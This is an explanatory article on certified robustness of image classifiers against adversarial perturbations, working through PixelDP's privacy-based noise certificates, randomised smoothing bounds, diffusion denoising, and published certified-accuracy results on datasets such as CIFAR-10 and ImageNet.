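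The paper gives two formulas for Laplace noise, which differ by a factor of √2. The first, σ = √2 · Δ · r / ε, uses σ for the standard deviation. The second, used to compute certificates, omits the √2 and is correct only if σ means the scale b. Laplace noise of scale b has a standard deviation of √2 · b, so the example's radius of 1.45b equals about 1.02 standard deviations. Using the standard deviation in the second formula would overstate the radius by 41%.

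### What do these radii mean for a picture?

Suppose Laplace and Gaussian noise both have a standard deviation of 0.141, or 36 levels out of 255. For Laplace noise this means b = 0.1, and the L1 radius is 0.145. The certificate covers a change of up to 36 levels to one colour value, or a one-level change to each of 36 values. With Gaussian noise, the L2 radius is 0.068, which covers a change of only 17 levels to one value but a one-level change to each of about 300 values. Gaussian noise is therefore better against faint changes spread over many pixels, while Laplace noise is better against larger changes to a few.

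Neither comes close to the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, which allows every value to change by 8 levels, a change with an L2 size of 1.74. To certify a change of that size with Gaussian noise and the same scores, σ would have to be about 3.6 times the range from black to white. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that their L-infinity guarantees are weak and need tighter bounds.

Adding more noise doesn't necessarily increase the certified radius. The radius is proportional to the noise only if the scores stay the same, and noisier images usually bring the scores closer together. If doubling σ changed the scores in the example from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.70 and 0.25, the certified L2 radius would fall by about 30%, from 0.48 to 0.33 times the original σ.

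## How does PixelDP certify a prediction in a real network, and how well did it do?

PixelDP adds a layer of random noise to an ordinary network, runs the network many times on the same image and averages the scores. Lecuyer and colleagues published tests of it on five datasets in 2018 and 2019. PixelDP was the first defence to certify predictions on ImageNet.

### From an image to a certified radius

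Before training, the designer picks the attack size used to set the amount of noise, called the design size. In the L2 tests, Lecuyer and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.05. The Gaussian noise formula then gives a standard deviation σ of 2.54 times the design size, or 0.254 for a design size of 0.1.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network with this design size receives a picture of a cat:

1. The first layer turns the picture into a new list of numbers. Its sensitivity is at most 1, so an attack of L2 size 0.1 moves these numbers by at most 0.1.
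2. The noise layer adds a separate random draw, with standard deviation 0.254, to each number.
3. The rest of the network turns the noisy numbers into ten scores.
4. The system repeats this 300 times with fresh noise and averages the scores. Suppose the averages are 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for dog, the runner-up.
5. It calculates how far these averages could be from the true ones. With 300 runs the margin is 0.10, so the true average is at least 0.80 for cat and at most 0.15 for any other label.
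6. It puts 0.80 and 0.15 into the robustness condition and finds the largest attack size at which the condition still holds.

The certified radius is 0.29σ, or about 0.073. If the averages were known exactly, the radius would be about 0.12. The certified radius of a prediction can therefore be smaller or larger than the design size, and a picture whose top two labels have close scores may get no certificate.

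### Where should the noise go?

PixelDP has to scale its noise to the sensitivity of the computation before it, so the best place to add the noise is where that sensitivity is easy to calculate. The simplest choice is the image itself, where the sensitivity is exactly 1.

The calculation is still easy after the first layer because in most image networks this layer is linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, a layer might have two inputs, a and b, and the outputs 0.6a + 0.3b and 0.8a + 0.4b. Raising a by 0.1 raises the outputs by 0.06 and 0.08, an L2 change of 0.1. An attacker who changes both inputs can move the outputs by up to 0.112 with a change of the same L2 size. The layer's L2 sensitivity is therefore 1.12, the largest singular value of its weight matrix.

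To add the noise deeper in the network, the designer has to multiply the sensitivities of all the layers before it. Three layers with a sensitivity of 2 each give a limit of 8, even if together they never amplify a change to the picture that much. The noise has to match this limit, so it will often be larger than necessary. Some common layers, such as batch normalisation, don't fit this calculation. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early and relying on the post-processing property for the rest of the network.

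To avoid changing the classifier's design, they also tried adding the noise inside an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, placed in front of the classifier. An auto-encoder is much smaller than a large classifier, so it trains faster. This made the ImageNet test practical. They trained a small auto-encoder, attached it to an existing Inception-v3 network and trained the combination for another 20,000 steps with the auto-encoder fixed.

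*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) built on this idea by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of a classifier that needs no retraining. Newer versions use a diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned to remove noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that these models misjudge the noise, so the cleaned pictures differ from the ones the classifier learned from, and the difference grows with the noise level. They address this by training the classifier on cleaned pictures, using the noise that confuses it most.

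### Why nothing may bypass the noise

Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and feed it in again later. If a skip connection starts before the noise layer and ends after it, the later layers receive the attacker's change without noise. The post-processing property no longer applies, because those layers are using the original data again. In the worst case, the network could classify from the noise-free data alone, and its scores would be as easy to manipulate as before.

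Skip connections that start after the noise layer are safe because they carry only noisy values, so Lecuyer and colleagues could use a ResNet, which relies heavily on skip connections.

A later layer can look at the picture again if that second look has its own noise. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, proved how to combine the guarantees. (Mathias Lecuyer is also an author of that paper.) Two looks with Gaussian noise σ₁ and σ₂ give the same certificate as one look with noise σ, where

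1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Two looks at σ = 0.5 therefore count as one look at σ = 0.35. Lyu and colleagues use the first look to find the parts of the picture that matter and mask the rest, which lets them add less noise in the second look when defending against L-infinity attacks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same principle to a diffusion model that looks at the noisy input repeatedly as it rebuilds the picture.

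### Keeping the sensitivity fixed during training

The certificate requires noise only at prediction time, so in theory the network could be trained without it. When Lecuyer and colleagues tried this, certified accuracy fell almost to zero, because the network had never learned to classify noisy inputs. They therefore kept the noise on during training, with one random draw per example. This trains the network to give the correct label a high score across the range of likely noise, which also increases that label's lead over the others, as the certificate requires.

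When the noise comes after the first layer, training can reduce its effect by enlarging the weights before it. If those weights become ten times as large, so do the layer's outputs, and the noise hardly matters. But the layer's sensitivity also grows tenfold, so a certificate that assumes a sensitivity of 1 would be false.

The training procedure prevents this by resetting the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. For L1 attacks, it rescales the weights attached to each input. For L2 attacks, it adjusts the weight matrix after every training step so that its largest singular value stays at 1. The layers after the noise don't need these limits.

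Lecuyer and colleagues also had to remove a standard preparation step from their ResNet, because it rescales each picture by its own statistics and so makes the sensitivity different for every input. Removing it happened to improve the undefended network's accuracy.

None of this slows training much. A training step on CIFAR-10 took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.65. Adversarial training slows it far more.

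### How accurate are the averages?

The margin in step 5 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent draws between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true average. For K labels and confidence level η, the margin is

error = √( ln(2K / (1 − η)) / (2n) )

With ten labels and 95% confidence, 2K / (1 − η) is 20 / 0.05 = 400, and its logarithm is 5.99. The margin is √(5.99 / 600), or about ±0.10, for 300 runs and about ±0.017 for 10,000 runs. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The number of labels matters much less. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 300 runs give a margin of ±0.13.

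In the cat example, 10,000 runs would raise the certified radius from 0.29σ to 0.45σ, close to the 0.48σ that exact averages would allow.

Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds because it has to hold however the scores vary. Lecuyer and colleagues also tried counting votes, so that each run gives 1 to its top label and 0 to the others. Votes allow an exact calculation called the Clopper–Pearson interval. If all 300 runs choose cat, the interval's lower bound for cat's true share of the votes is 98%, at the same 95% confidence for all ten labels. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only 90%, which reduces the certified radius from about 0.54σ to about 0.39σ.

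Counting votes also pushes the averages further apart, since a run that gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4 counts as a full vote for cat. This raised certified accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under actual attacks. The main results use ordinary scores.

At 95% confidence, the calculation may fail for up to one image in 20. An attacker who submits the same image 100 times could get up to about five invalid certificates on average. A system that faces repeated attempts needs a higher confidence level, which widens the margin relatively little because the margin depends on the logarithm of the allowed failure rate. At 99.9% confidence, the margin for 300 runs is only ±0.13.

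### How much ordinary accuracy did the noise cost?

Lecuyer and colleagues trained up to four networks per dataset, with different design sizes. They used Inception-v3 for ImageNet, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and SVHN, and a small network for MNIST. These are the accuracies on unaltered test pictures:

| Design size | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
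|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

At a design size of 0.1, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on digits held up better under noise than accuracy on photographs, but at a design size of 1.0 the MNIST network did barely better than guessing. At 0.1, CIFAR-100 lost about twice as much accuracy as CIFAR-10, although both used the same kind of network and the same image size. With 100 classes, the network probably depends more on details that the noise hides.

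### How much could PixelDP certify?

On ImageNet, the network with a design size of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at an L2 radius of 0.09. The network with a design size of 0.3 reached 40% at a radius of 0.2. A radius of 0.09 covers a change of 23 levels to one colour value, so these guarantees cover only very small changes.

More noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the network with a design size of 0.03 was best up to a radius of 0.03. Beyond that the 0.1 network did better, and above 0.14 the 0.3 network overtook it.

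The noise formula limits the certified radius to 0.57σ, which helps explain these crossovers. The limit is 0.043 for the 0.03 network and 0.145 for the 0.1 network. As the radius approaches this limit, a network loses all its certificates, however accurate its predictions are. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which attack sizes matter.

On MNIST, the 0.3 network certified 91.6% of the test digits at a radius of 0.19 and 65% at 0.39.

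Whether Laplace or Gaussian noise worked better also depended on the amount of noise. Against L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, at a design size of 0.1, Laplace noise gave a certified accuracy of 73% at a radius of 0.19, compared with 65.4% for Gaussian noise. At a design size of 0.3, Gaussian noise was consistently about 1.5 percentage points better. The 65.4% figure is puzzling, because with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 the formula shouldn't certify any L1 radius above 0.145. These networks may have used other settings.

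### How did it do against actual attacks?

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures from each dataset with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they adapted to the noise by averaging gradients. As a check, they ran a version of projected gradient descent with 15 random starts, which was slightly less effective.

PixelDP improved accuracy against attacks well beyond the certified radii. At an L2 attack size of 0.5, the undefended Inception-v3 kept 11% accuracy on ImageNet, while the network with a design size of 0.1 kept over 60%. Lecuyer and colleagues showed in a 2019 talk that a change of size 0.52 was enough to make the undefended network misclassify a giant panda. At an attack size of 1.5, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 30% for the 0.1 network and about 39% for the network with a design size of 0.3. These accuracies are not certified, and a better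 attack could lower them.

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 was with an adversarially trained model from Aleksander Madry's lab, which was then the strongest defence without a proof. On unaltered pictures, PixelDP was 87.0% accurate and the Madry model was 87.3% accurate. Under L2 attacks of size up to about 1.2, PixelDP matched the Madry model or did slightly better. The L2 comparison favours PixelDP, because its noise was set for L2 attacks and the Madry model had trained against L-infinity attacks.

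The Madry model was clearly more accurate than PixelDP under L-infinity attacks. At an attack size of 0.01, a change of up to about 2.5 levels per colour value, PixelDP kept 69% accuracy and the Madry model about 77%. At 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to 0% and the Madry model's to 22%.

Lecuyer and colleagues then looked only at predictions with a certified radius above 0.05, which covered more than 60% of the pictures. These predictions were 93.9% accurate. Under L2 attacks of size up to about 1.1, they were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the Madry model's predictions. But the Madry model's accuracy was measured on every picture, including the hard ones. A fairer test would also have left out that model's least confident predictions.

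RobustOpt, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, was an earlier certified defence. Its largest released model, a small network for SVHN, was 79.6% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 93.1% for PixelDP. Under L2 attacks of size 0.5, RobustOpt was less than 20% accurate and PixelDP more than 55%. Much of this advantage comes from PixelDP's larger network, though PixelDP was designed to be able to defend larger networks. Under L-infinity attacks, PixelDP was slightly more accurate at size 0.015 (58.8% against 57.1%) but less accurate at 0.03 (22.8% against 32.7%).

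The gap was much wider for L-infinity certificates. RobustOpt certified 91.6% of MNIST digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. A digit has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.1 gives an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. To match RobustOpt through its L2 guarantee, PixelDP would have needed 91.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.8, about 15 times the 0.19 it achieved. On SVHN, it would have needed about 5.6 times the radius it achieved.

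### What do the repeated runs cost?

A single run on one image took 0.01 seconds on the test machine. Running ten noisy copies together took 0.02 seconds, 100 took 0.13 seconds and 1,000 took 1.23 seconds. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a proper certificate typically needed 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. An operator can get the answer sooner by spreading the runs over several processors, though the total computation stays the same.

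Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster, because the system only has to find the highest average. Usually 25 runs were enough, and they took about three times as long as one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar number for an easy picture. With ten labels and 95% confidence, 25 runs can separate two averages that are 0.7 apart, but it takes about 1,200 if they are only 0.1 apart.

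Later work on randomised smoothing, as PixelDP's approach is now known, uses far more runs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used 100 runs to pick a label and another 100,000 to certify it at 99.9% confidence. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Its formula can certify much larger multiples of σ than PixelDP's, but only if nearly every run gives the top label. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 runs even if they all give the same label.

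Cohen and colleagues also gave a faster procedure for prediction alone, which declines to answer when the vote is too close. With 100 runs, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and declined 12% of the time. With 10,000 runs, it declined 1% of the time. An attacker can often make the system decline without breaking any certificate, because a change just inside the certified radius can leave the correct label too narrowly ahead for a limited number of runs to settle the vote.

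Certifying a prediction still takes a lot of computation. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives 100,000 runs per image as the usual number and proposes a method that stops as soon as the result is clear. This suits an operator who only needs to know whether a prediction is robust at one radius. *RRISE* (2026) notes that other methods use fewer runs on easy images, but describes certification by repeated runs as still hard to use where answers have to come quickly. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a direct calculation on the model's output probabilities, and report that this cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten.

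## How tight is the privacy-based guarantee, and what has improved on it?

PixelDP's certified radii are valid but much smaller than the noise can guarantee. With average scores of 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added directly to the image, its formula certifies an L2 radius of 0.48σ. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the same noise and scores guarantee a radius of 1.46σ, about three times as large. Only the calculation changes, so the network needs no retraining.

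The two calculations already disagree at an attack size of 0.48σ. Under PixelDP's formula, an attack of this size could lower cat's score to 0.28 and raise dog's to the same value, but no such attack can actually lower cat's score below 0.79 or raise dog's above 0.12.

### A first improvement from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept PixelDP's noise but used a different measure of how far an attack can move the distribution of noisy images. An (ε, δ) guarantee limits the ratio between two probabilities and sets aside a small allowance for exceptions. Rényi divergence averages a power of that ratio instead:

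D_λ(P‖Q) = log E_Q[(P/Q)^λ] / (λ − 1)

P and Q are the two distributions, and the order λ, a number above 1, sets how heavily large ratios count. The certificate follows in three steps:

1. Adding Gaussian noise to two images that are r apart gives two distributions with a divergence of exactly λr²/(2σ²).
2. Running the network on the noisy image can't increase the divergence, so the shares of noisy copies that receive each label can't move farther apart than this.
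3. If the top label has share p and the runner-up has share q, changing the winner requires a divergence of at least

C = −log(1 − p − q + 2m), where m = (½p^(1−λ) + ½q^(1−λ))^(1/(1−λ))

The prediction is therefore safe at any attack size below σ√(2C/λ), and the operator can use whichever order λ gives the largest radius. For shares of 0.90 and 0.05, a λ close to 1 gives a radius of 1.22σ, while the best λ, about 1.4, gives 1.25σ.

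The same approach improves the guarantee for Laplace noise. With noise of scale b, the certified L1 radius becomes −b · ln(1 − p + q), which is 1.90b for these shares, compared with PixelDP's 1.45b. Li and colleagues report that other researchers had proved this L1 bound can't be improved when there are only two labels.

Li and colleagues also added a training penalty for any difference between the network's scores on a clean picture and on a noisy copy. They did this because a certificate depends on how consistently the network labels noisy copies, and it is much easier to make a network resist random noise than deliberate attacks. They report that the penalty significantly increased the certified radii.

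### The worst network consistent with the scores

Cohen and colleagues replaced these general inequalities with an exact calculation of what an attacker can achieve. Their certified radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28 and 5% lies below −1.64, the formula gives (σ/2) · (1.28 + 1.64), or 1.46σ.

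To derive it, suppose that a network labels 90% of a picture's noisy copies as cat, and that an attacker then moves the picture by r. We know nothing else about the network, so we have to find which of the networks that fit this description would lose the most cat labels.

This is a problem in hypothesis testing. A statistician receives one noisy picture and has to decide whether it came from the original or the altered version. A network that sorts noisy pictures into "cat" and "not cat" is also such a test, and the network that loses the most cat labels is the best possible one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the best test applies a cutoff to the ratio of the noisy picture's likelihoods under the two versions. With Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far the noisy picture lies along the direction of the attack. The worst network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles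 to that direction and labels everything on the near side as cat.

For this network to label 90% of the original's noisy copies as cat, the boundary has to lie 1.28σ from the original. An attack of size σ brings the picture within 0.28σ of the boundary, and 61% of the noisy copies are then still labelled as cat. In general, the attack can lower the top share to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and by the same argument can raise the runner-up's share to no more than

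Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ)

At an attack size of σ, the dog share can reach 26%. The two limits meet at 43% when r is 1.46σ.

The improvement is larger for confident predictions, because PixelDP's formula can't certify more than 0.57σ whatever the scores:

| Top score | Runner-up | PixelDP | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.17σ | 0.49σ | 0.60σ |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48σ | 1.25σ | 1.46σ |
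| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |

The two later bounds concern the share of noisy copies that receive each label, whereas PixelDP averages the scores. The comparison is still fair because a later result, noted by Cohen and colleagues, covers any average of scores between 0 and 1. If E is such an average, an attack of size r can change Φ⁻¹(E) by at most r/σ.

Many implementations estimate only the top label's share, p, and treat all other labels as one, so q = 1 − p. The radius then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 1.28σ in the cat example.

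### In what sense is this radius the best possible?

Nobody can prove a larger L2 radius from p, q and σ alone. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation beyond the radius, some network with the flat boundaries described above has the same shares p and q on the original picture but a different smoothed label on the altered one.

A real network won't necessarily fail just outside its certified radius, because the worst network depends on the direction of the attack, and a trained network's boundaries are unlikely to match it. An exception is a linear classifier with two labels, for which the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. To certify a larger radius for other networks, one needs to know more about them than the two shares, or use a different kind of noise.

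The formula also doesn't contain the number of pixels. A fixed L2 change becomes fainter when an attacker spreads it over more pixels, so large photographs could be at a disadvantage if σ stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues argue that an operator can increase σ, and with it the radius, because larger versions of a photograph remain recognisable under more noise.

On ImageNet, Cohen et al. certified 49% of test photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.0. PixelDP had certified 40% at 0.2. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 levels to one pixel, or of 8 levels to 1,000 pixels.

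### Was differential privacy the problem?

Cohen and colleagues called the method randomised smoothing because their analysis didn't use differential privacy. But privacy theory gives exactly the same radius if we describe the noise with a curve instead of a single pair (ε, δ).

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) introduced this description a few months after their paper. It considers an observer who sees a private output and has to guess which of two databases produced it. The observer can raise a false alarm, by guessing the second database when the first is correct, or miss the second database when it is the true source. A trade-off function gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false alarm rate u. For Gaussian noise it is

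G_μ(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − u) − μ)

For noise added directly to an image, μ = r/σ. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) derives this curve from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Cohen and colleagues' proof also builds on. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the curve as the tightest possible account of the privacy that Gaussian noise provides.

Cohen and colleagues' radius follows if we use the network's label to make the guess:

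1. Guess "altered" whenever the network doesn't answer cat. The false alarm rate on the original picture is 1 − p. On the altered picture, the guess is wrong whenever the network answers cat, so the miss rate is the new cat share. That share must be at least G_μ(1 − p), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − μ).
2. Guess "altered" whenever the network answers dog. The false alarm rate is now q, and the miss rate is 1 minus the new dog share. The dog share can therefore be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + μ).
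3. The cat label is safe if the first limit exceeds the second, which means Φ⁻¹(p) − μ > Φ⁻¹(q) + μ. Replacing μ with r/σ gives r < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

PixelDP's guarantee was therefore loose because of how it summarised the noise. Part of the loss came from the standard formula for choosing the noise, which overstates δ. At an attack size of 0.48σ with ε = 1, that formula gives δ = 0.143. The trade-off curve gives the smallest valid value:

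δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

The exact δ is only about 0.005. Computing δ exactly in PixelDP's own robustness condition and choosing the best ε would raise the certified radius from 0.48σ to about 1.13σ.

The rest of the loss, from 1.13σ to 1.46σ, comes from using a single pair (ε, δ). Each pair puts a straight-line limit on the error rates, but the true limit is a curve. PixelDP's condition uses one line for the top label and one for the runner-up, and they can't both touch the curve at the points given by the two labels' probabilities.

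### One framework for the different bounds

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues put these approaches into a common framework in 2020. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) explains how it works. An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ, using the ratio of their probabilities. One first uses one or more of these measures to calculate how much an allowed attack can change the noisy input's distribution. One then finds the new shares of the top label, the runner-up and all other labels combined that bring the top two as close to a tie as those limits allow. These three shares are the only unknowns, however large the network is. If the top label still leads, the prediction is certified.

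The choice of measure determines how tight the certificate is. A pair (ε, δ) bounds one "hockey-stick" divergence by δ. Rose and Oprea explain that this family of divergences characterises the tightest certificates, while Rényi divergences are easier to combine across independent sources of noise. A designer using complicated noise may therefore accept a smaller radius to keep the calculation feasible.

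### Cleaning the picture after adding noise

Because of the post-processing property, cleaning each noisy copy with a denoiser before classifying it does not weaken the certificate. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and others combined a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, showing that both parts can be existing models.

A diffusion model learns to clean pictures at many noise levels. Its training mixes a picture x with random noise z:

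√a · x + √(1 − a) · z

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. To use the model for smoothing, the system finds the a at which √((1 − a)/a) equals σ and multiplies the noisy picture by √a. For σ = 1, a is 0.5 and the factor is about 0.71. The diffusion model then estimates the noise in a single step, and the system subtracts the estimate. Using many small steps would take longer, and the errors could accumulate.

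A short formula explains why Hedayatnia and colleagues found that cleaned pictures drift further from the originals as the noise increases. If the model's estimate of the noise is ẑ, the cleaned picture is

x + σ · (z − ẑ)

The remaining error is therefore the misjudged part of the noise multiplied by σ. Even if the model were equally accurate at every noise level, doubling σ would double the error. The denoised image can look clean but contain details that weren't in the original, and these can cause the classifier to mislabel it. Such mistakes lower accuracy and shrink the certified radii, but the certificates stay valid.

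### Looking at the picture more than once

The privacy view is most useful when a system looks at the picture several times and each look depends on what it found before. In such a system, the final answer depends on a whole sequence of noisy results, so it is hard to work out the best test for telling two pictures apart. Gaussian differential privacy has a simple rule for combining the looks. If their guarantees are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the combined guarantee is

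μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

Each μ is r divided by that look's noise, so this gives the combined noise level in Lyu and colleagues' Adaptive Randomized Smoothing. Their certified radius is Cohen and colleagues' formula with the combined noise level in place of σ, so the two formulas are identical when there is only one look.

In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the noise in each look is fixed in advance. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, the 2025 extension, lets it depend on earlier results. The system starts from pure noise and rebuilds the picture in 20 steps. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean picture, and the system shifts this prediction slightly towards the input picture and adds fresh noise to hide the difference. Each shift still reveals a little about the input, so a privacy filter adds up the squared guarantees for each pixel and stops the system from using the input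 once the total reaches a preset limit. The remaining steps are post-processing. If that limit corresponds to a single look with noise σ, the usual radius formula applies.

The gains so far are small. These are the shares of 250 ImageNet photographs that each method labelled correctly with some certificate, however small its radius:

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One denoising step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
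| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive method, one run | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Adaptive method, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

DensePure is an earlier method that also denoises in several steps but doesn't use the real picture during those steps. With five votes each, the adaptive method beats it by three photographs at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0. Most of the improvement over a single denoising step comes from taking a majority vote over five denoised versions, which helps both methods about equally.

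### Why discarding noisy copies can break a certificate

Discarding some of the noisy copies, unlike changing every copy, isn't post-processing. A system might discard copies on which the classifier is unsure, or copies outside a set of permitted inputs. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the label can then change within the radius that the usual formula certifies.

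In the simplest example, the input is a single number and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the classifier labels negative numbers as cat and positive numbers as dog, and the system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1. For an input of −0.1, 18.4% of all copies are kept and labelled cat, and 13.6% are kept and labelled dog. Cat therefore has 57.6% of the votes that count, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19. That radius is too large, because the smoothed label changes at 0, only 0.1 from the input.

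The formula fails because an attack also changes how many copies survive. The solution is to count discarded copies in the total. With shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, the formula gives

½ · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

This is the exact distance to the boundary. The correction doesn't change the predictions, because dividing every label's share by the same number doesn't change which label has the largest share.

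Khilji and colleagues prove that the shares among surviving copies still give a valid radius if the permitted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted inputs stays inside the set. For example, the set of pictures whose values all lie between 0 and 1 is convex. A system can also move a copy back into the permitted set instead of discarding it, for instance by clipping values that are too high or too low. This is ordinary post-processing, and the radius stays valid for any permitted set.

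The mistake also occurs in published code. Khilji and colleagues tested a released CIFAR-10 model that discarded noisy copies unless the classifier gave some label a probability above 0.9. The released calculation counted 60.07% of the test images as certified at a radius of 0.5. Including the discarded copies reduced this to 32.02%, and the same model without the filter certified 39.17%. Among 128 images selected without looking at the model's output, they found 12 where a change inside the claimed radius altered the label.

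Li and colleagues' Rényi bound is looser in the ordinary case but useful here. It works directly with the shares among the surviving copies, for filters where Khilji and colleagues could limit how widely those copies spread in any direction. In one test with 2,000 images, it certified 892 at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 from counting discarded copies. Using no filter was still better, with 948.

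### Can each picture have its own noise level?

As the PixelDP tests showed, a fixed noise level σ forces a designer to choose between small and large radii. Some pictures tolerate much more noise than others, so choosing σ separately for each picture would help.

An attacker could change the picture in a way that also changes the choice of σ. The radius formula compares two pictures under the same noise, so it doesn't apply in that case. Some earlier methods avoided this problem by storing a region around each test picture and keeping σ fixed inside it, but then how one picture is treated can depend on which pictures came before it.

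Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a certificate remains valid if the noise level σ is constant within the certified radius. In their system, one smoothed model chooses a noise level from a short list and certifies that choice. A second classifies the picture with that noise level and certifies the label. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so if the noise level can't change within 0.6 and the label can't change within 0.9, the certificate covers 0.6. Each certificate has a small probability of being wrong, so the system allows each one half of the total failure rate.

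Sun and colleagues compared this with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that always uses the largest noise level that yields a certificate. These are certified accuracies on ImageNet:

| Noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
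| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing doesn't beat the better fixed noise level at any of these radii, even though its classifier had extra training for the task and the fixed-noise classifier had none. Its advantage is that one system covers the whole range. Fixed noise of 0.5 certifies nothing at a radius of 2.0, because 10,000 noisy runs can't certify a radius of more than about 3.2 times the noise level, even if they all agree. Multiscale does better than dual smoothing at 2.0 but worse at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

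On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing certified 45.27% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 39.15% for Multiscale. A fixed σ of 0.25 certified 57.02% at that radius but none at 1.0. Dual smoothing took about 60% longer per picture than ordinary smoothing.

The theorem also allows a different classifier for each noise level. The first model then selects the classifier for each image, so a designer can replace one classifier without retraining the others.

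### How much can models certify now?

At an L2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 37% in 2019, and Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64% in 2025. The table below leaves out some other methods, including DensePure, so its figures aren't necessarily the best reported. The 2019 row uses no denoiser, while the others all use the same diffusion model and an 87-million-parameter BEiT-v2 classifier:

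| Method | Pre-trained parts | σ | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | None | 0.25–1.0 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | Denoiser and classifier | 0.5–1.0 | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on cleaned pictures | Denoiser and classifier | 0.5–1.0 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
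| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Denoiser and classifier | 0.5–1.0 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

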